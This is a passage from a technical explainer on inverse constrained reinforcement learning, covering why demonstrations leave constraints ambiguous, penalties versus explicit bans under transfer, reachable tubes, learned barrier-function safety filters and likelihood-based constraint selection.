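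With more than two actions, an error in the assumed reward can also distort the relative costs. In the example with rewards of [0, 2, 2] and a policy of [0.4, 0.3, 0.3], the last two actions have the same inferred cost. If the learner is given a third reward of 2.5 instead, it will infer that the third action costs 22% more than the second.

A perfect expert's behaviour depends only on which options are better, so small errors in the learner's reward estimate often don't affect the constraints it infers. But an error that changes the order of the options can change the conclusion abruptly. Suppose S–w–G in the route graph really costs 5.1, slightly more than the demonstrated route's 5, but the learner believes it costs 4.9. The learner will conclude that something blocks S–w–G. Since w is the only unvisited junction on that route, an error of 0.2 leads the learner to treat w as guaranteed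 unsafe.

An error in the other direction is safer. If the learner assigns S–z–y–G a cost of 5.1 when the true cost is 4, it no longer infers that this route is blocked. Twelve forbidden sets then fit the observed behaviour instead of ten, and the true set is still among them.

Mistakes by the expert can have the same effect as errors in the reward. Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to learn alternative constraints from suboptimal demonstrations, ones that make those demonstrations optimal.

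### Inverse reward correction

If a constraint can pass for a penalty, a learner could simply infer the penalty. A common form of ICRL solves three nested problems:

$$\max_c\;\max_\lambda\;\min_\pi\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c),$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The innermost step looks for the policy that most outperforms the expert under the current penalised reward. The outer steps adjust the multiplier and the cost until no policy does better than the expert.

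The multiplier and the cost appear only as a product, so a single correction $\Delta r$ can replace $-\lambda c$:

$$\max_{\Delta r}\;\min_\pi\; J(\pi_E,\,r+\Delta r)-J(\pi,\,r+\Delta r).$$

Inverse reward correction replaces the explicit constraint with a learned correction to the reward, $\Delta r$. This loses nothing in the original environment as long as $\Delta r$ can represent the best penalty. According to Yue and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues showed experimentally in 2024 that this simpler method performs at least as well as ICRL, which raises the question of whether a learner needs explicit constraints.

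The feasible corrections $\Delta r$ are the feasible rewards of ordinary IRL with the known reward $r$ subtracted from each one, so knowing $r$ shifts the set without making it smaller. For a perfect expert, the set includes $\Delta r=-r$, which cancels the reward and makes every policy optimal.

Explicit costs allow an equally empty explanation. If rewards are nonnegative, we can set each action's cost equal to its reward and the budget equal to the expert's total reward. No policy may then earn more than the expert did, so the delivery robot that always takes the corridor is optimal. These costs also satisfy all three of Yue and colleagues' conditions for a feasible cost function.

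In their 2025 paper, Yue and colleagues compare how much data the two approaches need. The learner can query a simulator for any state and action, and samples them all equally often. It uses the samples to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy, and from these the feasible set. The error $\varepsilon$ is the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one, which is small only if every member of each set is close to some member of the other. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the following numbers of samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors:

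$$\text{reward correction: } \frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\quad \text{explicit costs: } \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

Explicit costs add a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. Yue and colleagues attribute this factor to an extra step. Before the learner assigns a cost to an action that the expert avoids, it has to estimate whether that action would have earned more reward than the expert's choice.

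The quantity $\sigma$ reflects how hard it is to tell whether a constraint is needed to explain why the expert avoids an action. It grows as the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour shrinks, because it takes many samples to tell when the action is almost as good. If that difference is ten times smaller, the bound can be up to 100 times larger.

Both formulas are upper limits on the data needed. The limit is higher for explicit costs, but this does not prove that every method with explicit costs needs more data. The two errors also measure different distances, one between sets of costs and the other between sets of reward corrections. Still, Yue and colleagues say the result agrees with Hugessen and colleagues' experiments. They also show that a correction may no longer keep an agent safe in a new environment.

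Merging the constraint into the reward can also work for hard constraints if the penalty has no upper limit. The 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a baseline that adds $\ln\zeta(s,a)$ to the reward, where $\zeta$ ranges from 1 for permitted actions to 0 for forbidden ones. An action with $\zeta=0.5$ loses only 0.69 in reward, but the penalty grows without limit as $\zeta$ approaches 0. The method adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to act so that a classifier cannot distinguish it from the expert.

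Gaurav and colleagues compared their constraint learner with a baseline adapted from the same imitation method. In one grid world, the two were about equally close to the expert's behaviour, with average dissimilarity scores of 1.26 for their method and 1.29 for the baseline. But the mean squared error in the recovered constraint was 0.04 for their method and 0.25 for the baseline. Similarity to the expert's behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a method has found the right constraint.

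### What a learner can infer without a reward

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) addresses the case where the learner has safe demonstrations but does not know the experts' rewards. The learner can still infer that some policies are safe. Average cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so if several experts act in the same environment and stay within the same cost budget, any mixture of their policies does too, whatever their rewards are.

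Suppose one delivery robot always takes the corridor, another always takes the stairs, and a third crosses the wet floor on half its trips and takes the corridor on the rest. A new robot could copy the second on half its trips and the third on the other half. It would cross the wet floor on a quarter of its trips, take the corridor on a quarter and take the stairs on half. Its average cost would be within the budget, although we know neither the costs nor the budget.

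A robot that splits its trips equally between the wet floor and the stairs has no such guarantee, because no mixture of the experts gives its behaviour. For example, the wet floor might have a cost of 1, the stairs 0.5 and the corridor 0, with a budget of 0.5. All three experts would then be within the budget, but this robot would exceed it with an average cost of 0.75.

This reasoning can show that behaviour is safe but never that anything is forbidden. To infer that the expert avoided something because of a rule, the learner has to assume that the expert would otherwise have wanted it. In the route graph, a learner without the travel costs can conclude only that S, d and G are allowed, so any of the 16 subsets of the other junctions could be the forbidden set.

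### Inferring both at once

Gaurav and colleagues say that a learner that infers both rewards and constraints needs a way to prefer some combinations over others. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, split an overall reward into a task reward and a remainder, which they treat as a soft constraint. Their method looks for the split that makes a policy guided by the task reward differ as much as possible from one guided by the constraint.

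In the two-action problem, the overall reward is [0, 1.10]. It could be the sum of a task reward of [0, 2] and a remainder of [0, −0.90]. An agent following only the task reward would take the second action 88% of the time, and one following only the remainder would take it 29% of the time. Splitting the reward into [0, 5] and [0, −3.90] widens the difference, to 99% and 2%. On its own, the rule would favour ever larger task rewards, so in this example the learner would also need a limit on their size. The demonstrations provide no evidence for where to set it.

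Jang and colleagues report task success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method in new simulated scenarios, and they also tested their method on two real robotic tasks. This is evidence that the preference for different policies suits those tasks. It may not suit a task where the reward and the constraint favour the same behaviour, as when a courier likes quiet streets and is also required to use them.

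A more recent method makes its assumptions about the form of the reward. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that several types of noisy expert share one set of forbidden states but have different preferences. Each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the kind of terrain. The learner does not know which type produced which trajectory. The method repeats these steps:

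1. Estimate how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of expert.
2. Update each type's weights using maximum entropy IRL.
3. Add unvisited states to the forbidden set as long as each addition makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely.

Restricting the reward in this way leaves some behaviour that the reward cannot explain but a constraint can. Suppose the experts often walk on rocks but avoid one rocky cell that would give them a better route. A low weight on rocks cannot explain this, because it would apply to every rocky cell. But if a constraint forbids all cells of one terrain type, a sufficiently negative weight on that terrain can explain the same trajectories.

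In the main experiment, one type of expert prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, and both must avoid water, which has its own feature. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, the method inferred a negative weight on water for both types and also marked the water cells as forbidden. The true weights on water were also negative, so the experts had a reason to avoid it even without the constraint. The demonstrations alone would not show how much of their avoidance was due to the constraint.

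The threshold in step 3 helps decide between the two explanations. Shah and colleagues warn that if it is too low, the method mistakes cells the experts merely disliked for walls, and if it is too high, the method misses real walls. In their experiment, the method also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither type of expert had visited them.

On a 5 by 5 grid, the method's mean squared error in the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single known reward. Allowing for several types of expert does not seem to explain the improvement. When Shah and colleagues reran their method 50 times with one type, the average error was also 0.027, and with two types it was 0.023. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 0.03. With two types, about 13% of the cells that the method marked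 as forbidden were allowed.

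## What the ambiguity does in a new environment

Explanations that fit the same demonstrations predict the same behaviour in the environment where the expert was recorded, but they can predict different behaviour once the dynamics, the rewards or the limits change. In the route graph, ten forbidden sets explain why the traveller takes S–d–G. If roadworks close junction d, the traveller will take S–w–G under the five sets without w, but will have no open route under the five sets with w.

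Adding a road can matter as much as closing one. Suppose the city builds a road from x to G with a cost of 1, so that S–x–G costs 2. Six of the ten sets contain x and forbid this route, while the other four allow it. A learner that had chosen {y} when the true set was {x, z} would have planned every earlier trip correctly, but once the new road opened, it would drive through x, which is forbidden.

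### Why a penalty can fail where a ban holds

In the original environment, a penalty in the reward can reproduce the behaviour of an expert that obeys a constraint. Yue and colleagues give an example in which the penalty and the constraint lead to different behaviour in a new environment. An agent can take either of two routes, and the one with the higher reward passes through an unsafe state. The expert takes the other. To explain this choice, a learner that uses inverse reward correction has to subtract more than 1 from the unsafe route's reward, say 1.5.

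| Route | Source reward | After the penalty | Target reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the source environment, where the demonstrations come from, the penalty of 1.5 keeps the agent on the safe route because the two rewards differ by only 1. In the target environment they differ by 2, so the agent enters the penalised state despite the penalty. If the learner had marked that state as forbidden, the agent would have avoided it whatever the rewards were.

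Yue and colleagues write the penalty as $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is the amount by which the penalty exceeds the gap in the source. Here $\beta$ is 0.5, and it is unrelated to the noise parameter. The gap in the target is then $1+2\beta$, which is larger than the penalty for every positive $\beta$.

The ban has an advantage because a learner with explicit costs assumes that the constraint is hard, which amounts to choosing an infinite penalty. The demonstrations don't support that assumption. They show only that the penalty is above 1, so 1.5 fits as well as 1,000. If the expert disliked the unsafe state but would accept it for 1.5 in extra reward, it would take the unsafe route in the target environment and the ban would be a mistake, though for a safety rule, wrongly forbidding a state is usually better than wrongly allowing it.

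Yue and colleagues work through a numerical example of the same failure in a grid of two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column. The goal, worth 10, is at the top of the same column, and the middle cell between them is forbidden. The discount factor is 0.7. From the cell just before the forbidden one, going straight on is worth 4.9 and stepping round it is worth 2.4, so any penalty above about 2.5 explains the detour, and they choose 3.

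In the target environment the goal is worth 20, and moves from four of the cells sometimes go astray. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 after the penalty, compared with 4.0 for the detour, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The higher reward alone would have caused this, because with the original dynamics the penalty no longer keeps the agent out once the goal is worth more than about 12.

Yue and colleagues also state the general condition. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in the source environment with the penalty included, and $Q'(s,a)$ its value in the target. The agent chooses the unsafe action $u$ in the target if, for every other action $a$,

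$$\big[Q'(s,u)-Q(s,u)\big]-\big[Q'(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big] \;>\; Q(s,a)-Q(s,u).$$

The right-hand side is the unsafe action's disadvantage in the original environment, and the left-hand side is how much more its value rises than the alternative's when the environment changes. In the grid, going straight on is originally worth 0.5 less than the detour. The new environment adds 4.9 to the value of going straight on and only 1.6 to the value of the detour. Values can change because of the rewards, the transitions or what the agent does afterwards, and any of these changes can stop a penalty from deterring the unsafe action.

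### What a transferred ban guarantees

Yue and colleagues give a safety lemma for hard constraints. It covers the state-action pairs where the action would earn more reward than the expert's own behaviour in both the source and target environments. According to the lemma, any feasible cost function from the source keeps the agent away from all of these pairs in the target.

The lemma requires temptation in the source, which gives the learner evidence of a rule, and in the target, which makes the rule relevant there. It does not cover the delivery robot's stairs, because they never tempted the robot. If the corridor closes, the stairs become the best option after the forbidden wet floor, and the lemma does not guarantee that they are safe to use.

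The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the inferred cost falls on the tempting action itself, when a feasible cost can arise later instead. In the route graph, entering x is tempting, and forbidding y is one feasible explanation of why the traveller doesn't do it. When the new road from x to G opens, entering x becomes even more tempting, so the lemma should cover it. But forbidding only y no longer keeps the traveller out of x. The lemma needs a further condition, such as a positive inferred cost for the tempting action itself.

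Forbidding every move that the expert did not make would keep an agent safe, but the agent could hardly do anything new. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how much value an agent can lose by using the inferred cost instead of the true one. They assume that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that the agent receives an entropy bonus. They also assume that, under every policy, the agent spends at least some fixed share of its time in each permitted state, which could hold if the agent might start anywhere.

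The size of the bound depends on three quantities:

- the distance between the inferred and the true cost, after allowing for potential shaping;
- the difference between the two environments' dynamics;
- the value that the inferred cost would lose with the new rewards but the old dynamics.

The difference in dynamics can be measured as an angle. A shaping term contains the expected potential of the next state, so each set of transition probabilities has its own space of shaping terms. The measure is the largest angle between the spaces for two sets of transition probabilities, which is zero if the dynamics are the same and at most 90 degrees.

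The bound shows which changes matter, but it is often too loose to show how much. The last of these quantities is divided by a constant that contains the factor $e^{-2R/(\alpha(1-\gamma))}$, where $R$ is the largest penalised reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. With $R=\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, dividing by this factor multiplies the loss by about 485 million. The proof also represents the hard constraint as a penalty with a finite multiplier, but no finite penalty makes an entropy-regularised agent avoid an action completely.

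### Tests in grids and on a simulated robot

Yue and colleagues compared penalties and explicit costs in four 7-by-7 grid worlds. The agent started in the bottom left corner, could move in eight directions, and had to reach a goal in another corner without entering the forbidden cells. In the source environments, it moved at random 5% of the time and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the target environments, it moved at random 10% of the time and the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15. The discount factor was 0.7. They ran each test with three random seeds.

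In the source environments, the agent converged to safe behaviour faster with the penalties than with the explicit costs. In the target environments, it entered forbidden cells with the penalties but avoided them with the explicit costs. Its reward with the explicit costs also approached that of an expert who knew the true constraint.

The experiment's design favours explicit costs. All the reward is at the goal, so raising it gives the agent a stronger incentive to take every forbidden shortcut, and a fixed penalty handles that change worst. The design also keeps the forbidden cells the same. The experiment confirms that the mechanism in the two-route example operates in larger problems, but it can't show how often real environments change in this way.

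Another test used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it travels. The constraint kept it from moving behind a certain line. For the target environment, Yue and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The penalty again stopped violations sooner in the source environment but failed to prevent them in the target, where the explicit cost did better. Because the rewards and observations changed together, the test doesn't show which caused the failure. Yue and colleagues name real-world robotics and large language models as future work.

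### When the constraint is a budget

Yue and colleagues accept that an inferred cost function does not guarantee safety in the target environment when the budget is above zero, because such a budget allows occasional visits to any state. They argue that it still transfers better than a penalty, because changing the rewards does not change the cost of any given policy.

They tested this in the first grid world with a budget of 0.015, raising the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The explicit cost kept the agent within its budget at every reward, but the penalty did so only up to a reward of 1.4.

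That result doesn't carry over to every budgeted constraint. Two constraints that lead to the same policy under the old rewards may lead to different policies under new ones. In the earlier three-action example, if only the rewards changed, a learner that mistook two separate caps for a joint cap would take the second action 53% of the time instead of 30%. The guarantee that Yue and colleagues prove for budgets therefore requires that the dynamics stay the same and that the policies that were optimal in the source are still optimal in the target.

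They also show how a change in the dynamics can make an inferred cost fail. Ignoring discounting, which affects all the numbers equally, suppose that passing through a certain cell costs 1 and the budget is 0.8. A learner that infers a cost of 0.85 correctly rules out the direct route through the cell. In the target environment, the agent slips sideways and misses the cell on one attempt in ten. The direct route now has a true expected cost of 0.9, which is still over budget, but the learner's estimate is only 0.765, so it allows the route. Any inferred cost between 0.8 and about 0.89 would lead to the same mistake, and the original demonstrations can't rule these values out.

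### Which rewards transfer

The same problem arises with rewards, even without any constraint. Suppose the two-room robot's reward depends on the room it is in and the move it attempts. In room A, the original reward is 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, and the equivalent shaped reward is 3 for staying and 4 for leaving. Now suppose the door between the rooms jams, so that an attempt to leave A ends in A. A perfect robot with the original reward stays and collects 1 per step, while one with the shaped reward pushes at the door forever and collects 4 per step.

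The shaped reward includes a bonus for leaving A that made sense only because leaving A took the robot to B, where the potential is lower. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask when a learner can avoid this kind of failure. They say that IRL generalises to a set of environments if, within each environment, all the rewards it might recover lead to the same optimal behaviour.

Their theorem concerns experts with entropy regularisation or a similar regulariser that keeps every action's probability above zero. The new environments combine any dynamics within some distance of the original, however small that distance, with any limit on the constraint costs, including no effective limit. IRL generalises to all of these environments if and only if every reward it might recover equals the true reward plus a constant.

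The "if" direction holds because adding the same constant to every reward never changes which policy is best. The "only if" direction holds because any neighbourhood of the original dynamics contains two sets of transition probabilities such that any two rewards whose difference is not constant lead to different behaviour under at least one set.

By the theorem's standard, any difference in behaviour is a failure, however small. If the two-room robot's door jammed on one attempt in a hundred, a noisy robot would behave slightly differently under the original and shaped rewards. Whether that difference matters depends on the application. The recovered rewards may also happen to agree in a particular new environment.

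If the reward can be any function of state and action, demonstrations from a single environment with more than one state never meet the theorem's condition, because they leave one potential per state free. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore restrict the reward to weighted sums of known features. Let the columns of $\Phi$ be the features. Let the columns of $\Xi$ be the shaping terms, one for each state's potential, together with the constraint costs. The features identify the reward exactly if

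$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi .$$

This rank condition means that no reward built from the features, apart from zero, can also be built from shaping terms and constraint costs.

Suppose the learner assumes that the two-room robot's reward depends only on which room it is in. The condition then fails, because a constant reward satisfies this assumption and is also a shaping term. If the learner also knows that the reward in room A is 0, the only remaining feature is being in room B. No shaping term has this form, so the condition holds ($3=1+2$), and the learner could work out the exact reward in room B from a noisy robot's behaviour.

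The condition fails again if a rule limits the time the robot spends in B, because the cost is then the same function as the feature. A robot that spends all the allowed time there shows only that B is worth at least a certain amount.

Checking the condition requires knowing the dynamics and the constraint costs. Even then, the result assumes that the true reward is in the chosen family, and a more restricted family is less likely to contain it.

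Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect on their grid of 36 cells. The expert received a reward of 0.5 in each of two cells and nothing elsewhere. A move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise ended in a random neighbouring cell. The expert could spend at most 2% of its time in each of the two restricted regions. They then used what each method had learned to predict what the expert would do without these limits.

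| Method | Cells that can carry a reward | Error in occupancy | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL | 20 on the boundary | 0.0000001 | Almost none |
| Constrained IRL | All 36 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained IRL | 20 on the boundary | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained IRL | All 36 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Only the family with 20 boundary cells satisfies the rank condition, and constrained IRL with this family recovered the reward almost perfectly. With all 36 cells, the method still lost little because it happened to find a reward close to the true one. The theory allows much larger errors in this case.

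For unconstrained IRL, the family with all 36 cells imitated the expert better while the limits were in force, but lost about twice as much value once they were removed. A reward that can fully encode the limits as preferences will reproduce them after they no longer apply. The test changed only the limits, so it provides no evidence about the other half of the theorem, which concerns changes in the dynamics.

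### Failure and unavoidable failure

A forbidden set can depend on the dynamics in a similar way. A car that brakes at $a$ metres per second squared needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop from speed $v$. If it cannot turn, its distance from a wall must be greater than this:

| Speed | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 25 m |

Both cars follow the same rule of not hitting the wall. In safe demonstrations, the car with weaker brakes is never 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, but the other car might be. The wall is the failure set. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which avoiding the wall is no longer certain, so it depends on the brakes as well as the wall. The usual definition of the tube also accounts for disturbances such as wind, and counts a state as safe only if the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance.

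The proof by Qadri and colleagues that exact ICRL recovers the tube relies on a classifier trained to separate the states that an unconstrained agent visits from those the expert visits. The best classifier gives state $s$ the score

$$\ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_E$ are the shares of time that the unconstrained agent and the expert spend there. A noisy unconstrained agent sometimes visits every state, so the score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. A safe expert never enters the tube, so if its noise takes it everywhere else, the states with infinite scores are the tube.

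Real demonstrations don't cover every safe state, so a practical method can only approximate the tube. The two cars in Qadri and colleagues' simulations differed only in how much they could change their speed and direction, with limits of 1.5 for the agile car and 0.7 for the other. Disturbances could push either car by up to 0.6, so the less agile car had little control to spare. A numerical solver computed the true tubes on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid of positions and headings.

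Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in the learned sets to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly. They also give accuracy scores over three random seeds, but according to the caption these compare the learned sets with the obstacle itself. The evidence that the learned sets match the tubes is therefore mainly visual.

The difference between the tube and the obstacle is easy to miss in experiments. An agent that can stop or turn almost instantly has a tube barely larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often test constraint learning on such agents, which gives the impression that the methods recover the obstacle.

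They did not test transferring a learned set to a different system, but they reasoned that a set learned from a less agile system should make a more agile one too cautious. With the set learned from the weaker brakes, the car with stronger brakes must stay more than 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although it could stop in 25 m. If it starts 30 m away at that speed, no plan satisfies the learned constraint, even though braking would stop it 5 m from the wall.

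In the opposite direction, they say that a set learned from a perfectly agile system transfers well, because it is just the obstacle, but that a set learned from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. The second claim does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that the moderately agile system's tube, which is the learned set, lies inside the less agile system's tube. The less agile system must already stay outside its own tube to avoid the obstacle, and it can do so for ever, so the learned set adds no restriction. At 20 m/s, for example, a car with weak brakes must begin braking more than 40 m from the wall, whether it has to avoid the strong-braked car's tube or only the wall.

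This works only if the planner looks ahead using the new car's own dynamics. A simpler controller might check only whether the car's current state is in the learned set. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, it would treat the state as safe because the car with stronger brakes could still stop, even though the car with weaker brakes would already be certain to crash.

Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward. Both the tube and a value function already account for future consequences, which makes planning easier in the original system but also makes them harder to use in other systems. The researchers suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics, or keeping only the states shared by the sets learned from several systems.

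### Learned sets as safety filters

For a controller that runs on the same system, the tube is more useful than the obstacle. A safety filter lets an ordinary controller run and intervenes only when the controller's next command would put safety at risk. The filter needs a set of states that the system can always remain inside, and the states outside the tube form the largest such set.

Control barrier functions are a common way to build these filters. Such a function $B$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the original one that satisfies

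$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it.

For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², $B$ can be its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, $B$ is 10 m. With $\alpha=1$ per second, $B$ may fall at no more than 10 m/s, so the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. At 40 m, $B$ is zero and the car has to brake fully. If $B$ were only the distance from the wall, the filter would let the car keep its speed until it was 20 m away, which is too late to stop.

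In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train these functions without being told which states are unsafe. They need safe demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety. They first learn a constraint by comparing the states the expert visits with those the reference controller visits when it must respect the current estimate of the constraint. They then use the constraint to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural network on the labelled states to serve as $B$.

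They tested the filters on four simulated systems. For comparison, they trained a second filter the same way but with the true safety labels.

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
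| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

On the quadrotor, two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations crashed in 66% and 75% of runs, so the new method clearly improves on them. But its filter still allows a crash in one run out of six, so it is not a safety certificate in the usual sense, and neural barrier functions come without a proof of correctness. Some of the crashes were due to a shortcut that searched a coarse grid of commands during training. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still well above the 1.5% achieved with true labels.

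The method also inherits the ambiguity of the constraint it learns. In the point robot's environment, the learned constraint marked distant areas as unsafe because the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle. Yang and Sibai note that the method also wrongly marks states the expert skipped as unsafe if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety. The results were also sensitive to the score threshold for labelling a state unsafe, which they set separately for each system, between 0.3 and 0.6.

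Yang and Sibai tested each filter on the same system that had produced its demonstrations. If wear reduced the car's maximum deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the car would need 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A filter trained on demonstrations from before the wear would still classify 45 m as safe.

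## Choosing by likelihood and by size

Ten forbidden sets explain the traveller's trip in the route graph, but a planner needs one. Scobee and Sastry choose by likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if a given set were forbidden. They model the expert as noisy, so some sets can explain the demonstrations better than others.

### Removing the trips the expert did not take

A noisy expert picks a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$. If the set $C$ is forbidden and excludes none of the $N$ demonstrations, their joint probability is

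$$P(\mathcal D \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^N e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)^N},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over the trajectories that $C$ still permits. If $C$ excludes even one demonstration, the probability is zero.

The learner knows the rewards, so the numerator is the same for every $C$, and the likelihood is highest when $Z(C)$ is smallest. Let $m(C)$ be the probability that an expert without constraints would take one of the trajectories that $C$ forbids. Forbidding them shrinks $Z$ by the factor $1-m(C)$, so the probability of each demonstration rises to

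$$P_C(\xi) = \frac{P_\varnothing(\xi)}{1-m(C)}.$$

Scobee and Sastry look for the most probable constraint given the demonstrations. Because they treat all candidates as equally probable beforehand, this is also the constraint with the highest likelihood. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible from trajectories the expert did not take, without excluding any that the expert did take. Their likelihood formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, but they offer it as an approximation for environments where chance has little effect on behaviour.

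In the route graph with $\beta=1$, a traveller without constraints takes one of the two lowest-cost routes on 89.9% of trips and S–d–G on 8.9%. Forbidding y removes both lowest-cost routes and raises the probability of S–d–G to $0.089/0.101 = 0.88$.

| Forbidden set | Routes left open | Probability of one S–d–G trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0.09 |
| {x} | All but S–x–y–G | 0.26 |
| {y} | S–d–G and S–w–G | 0.88 |
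| {x, z} | S–d–G and S–w–G | 0.88 |
| {y, w} | S–d–G | 1.00 |
| {x, y, z, w} | S–d–G | 1.00 |

A perfect optimiser could not have taken S–d–G if only x were forbidden. A noisy optimiser could have, but repeated trips soon make it implausible that only x is forbidden. Five trips along S–d–G are about 450 times as probable under {y} as under {x}.

The sets {y} and {x, z} leave the same routes open, so likelihood cannot separate them. Likelihood also favours forbidding more, because adding an unvisited state to the set can only increase $m(C)$. Forbidding everything the expert did not visit therefore always gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out this trivial answer and suggest avoiding it by limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, penalising large constraints, or adding constraints one at a time and stopping early.

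### A price for each forbidden state

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the log-likelihood for each forbidden state:

$$\text{score}(F) = \ln P(\mathcal D\mid F) - \alpha\,|F| .$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a traveller that always takes S–d–G, the scores are:

| Forbidden set | After 1 trip | After 7 trips | After 8 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.42 | −16.94 | −19.36 |
| {y} | −1.13 | −1.89 | −2.02 |
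| {x, z} | −2.13 | −2.89 | −3.02 |
| {y, w} | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| {x, y, z, w} | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |

The penalty favours {y} over {x, z} only because {y} contains fewer states. If the true set is {x, z}, the learner will choose the wrong set no matter how many trips it observes.

The choice between {y} and {y, w} depends on the number of trips observed. Each trip puts {y} another 0.127 behind, because a traveller who could use S–w–G would sometimes do so. At the eighth trip, the total loss exceeds the penalty for forbidding w, and {y, w} becomes the preferred set.

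Eight trips are weak evidence that w is forbidden, because a traveller free to use w would still have a 36% chance of avoiding it on all eight. The learner forbids w once the chance of avoiding it on every trip falls below $e^{-\alpha}$, which is 37% for $\alpha=1$ and 5% for $\alpha=3$. With $\alpha=3$, the learner needs 24 trips to forbid w and two to forbid y. The size penalty therefore also determines how much evidence a ban requires.

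The result also depends on whether the learner sums or averages the log-likelihoods of the trips. With a sum, the gain from forbidding w grows with the number of trips and eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. Averaging keeps the gain at 0.127 however many trips there are, so the learner would never forbid w if the penalty were 1.

In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues write the penalised objective as $\log m(C) - \alpha|C|$, using the logarithm of the probability removed in place of the log-likelihood. The two objectives have the same best set without a penalty, but their best sets can differ once a penalty is added. Under the survey's objective, any constraint that removes some probability and fits the demonstrations scores better than no constraint, because forbidding nothing removes no probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A learner using this objective would therefore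 forbid something even if the traveller behaved exactly like one without constraints.

### Why avoiding w counts as evidence

As with the delivery robot's stairs, avoiding w is evidence of a ban only if the expert is noisy, because a perfect optimiser would avoid the worse route anyway. The strength of this evidence depends on $\beta$, and so does the number of trips the learner needs before it forbids w at a price of 1:

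| $\beta$ | Share of trips through w if only y is forbidden | Trips before the learner forbids w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 4 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 8 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 404 |
| Perfect optimiser | 0% | Never |

The learner has to be told $\beta$ or estimate it, and an error can produce a false ban. Suppose w is open and the traveller is careful, with $\beta=3$, but the learner assumes $\beta=1$. Because w is a poor route, the traveller has a 98% chance of avoiding it on eight trips in a row. If that happens, the learner will wrongly forbid w.

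### Adding one constraint at a time

Finding the best penalised set can mean comparing every combination of states, and a grid of 81 cells has about $2.4\times10^{24}$ of them. Scobee and Sastry therefore use a greedy algorithm, which never reconsiders a choice. Its candidates are single states, single actions and single features of the environment, such as a type of terrain. It repeats these steps:

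1. Work out how a noisy expert would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration uses, find the share of the expected trips that would use it at least once.
3. Provisionally forbid the candidate with the largest share.
4. Keep the new constraint if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold. Otherwise discard it and stop.

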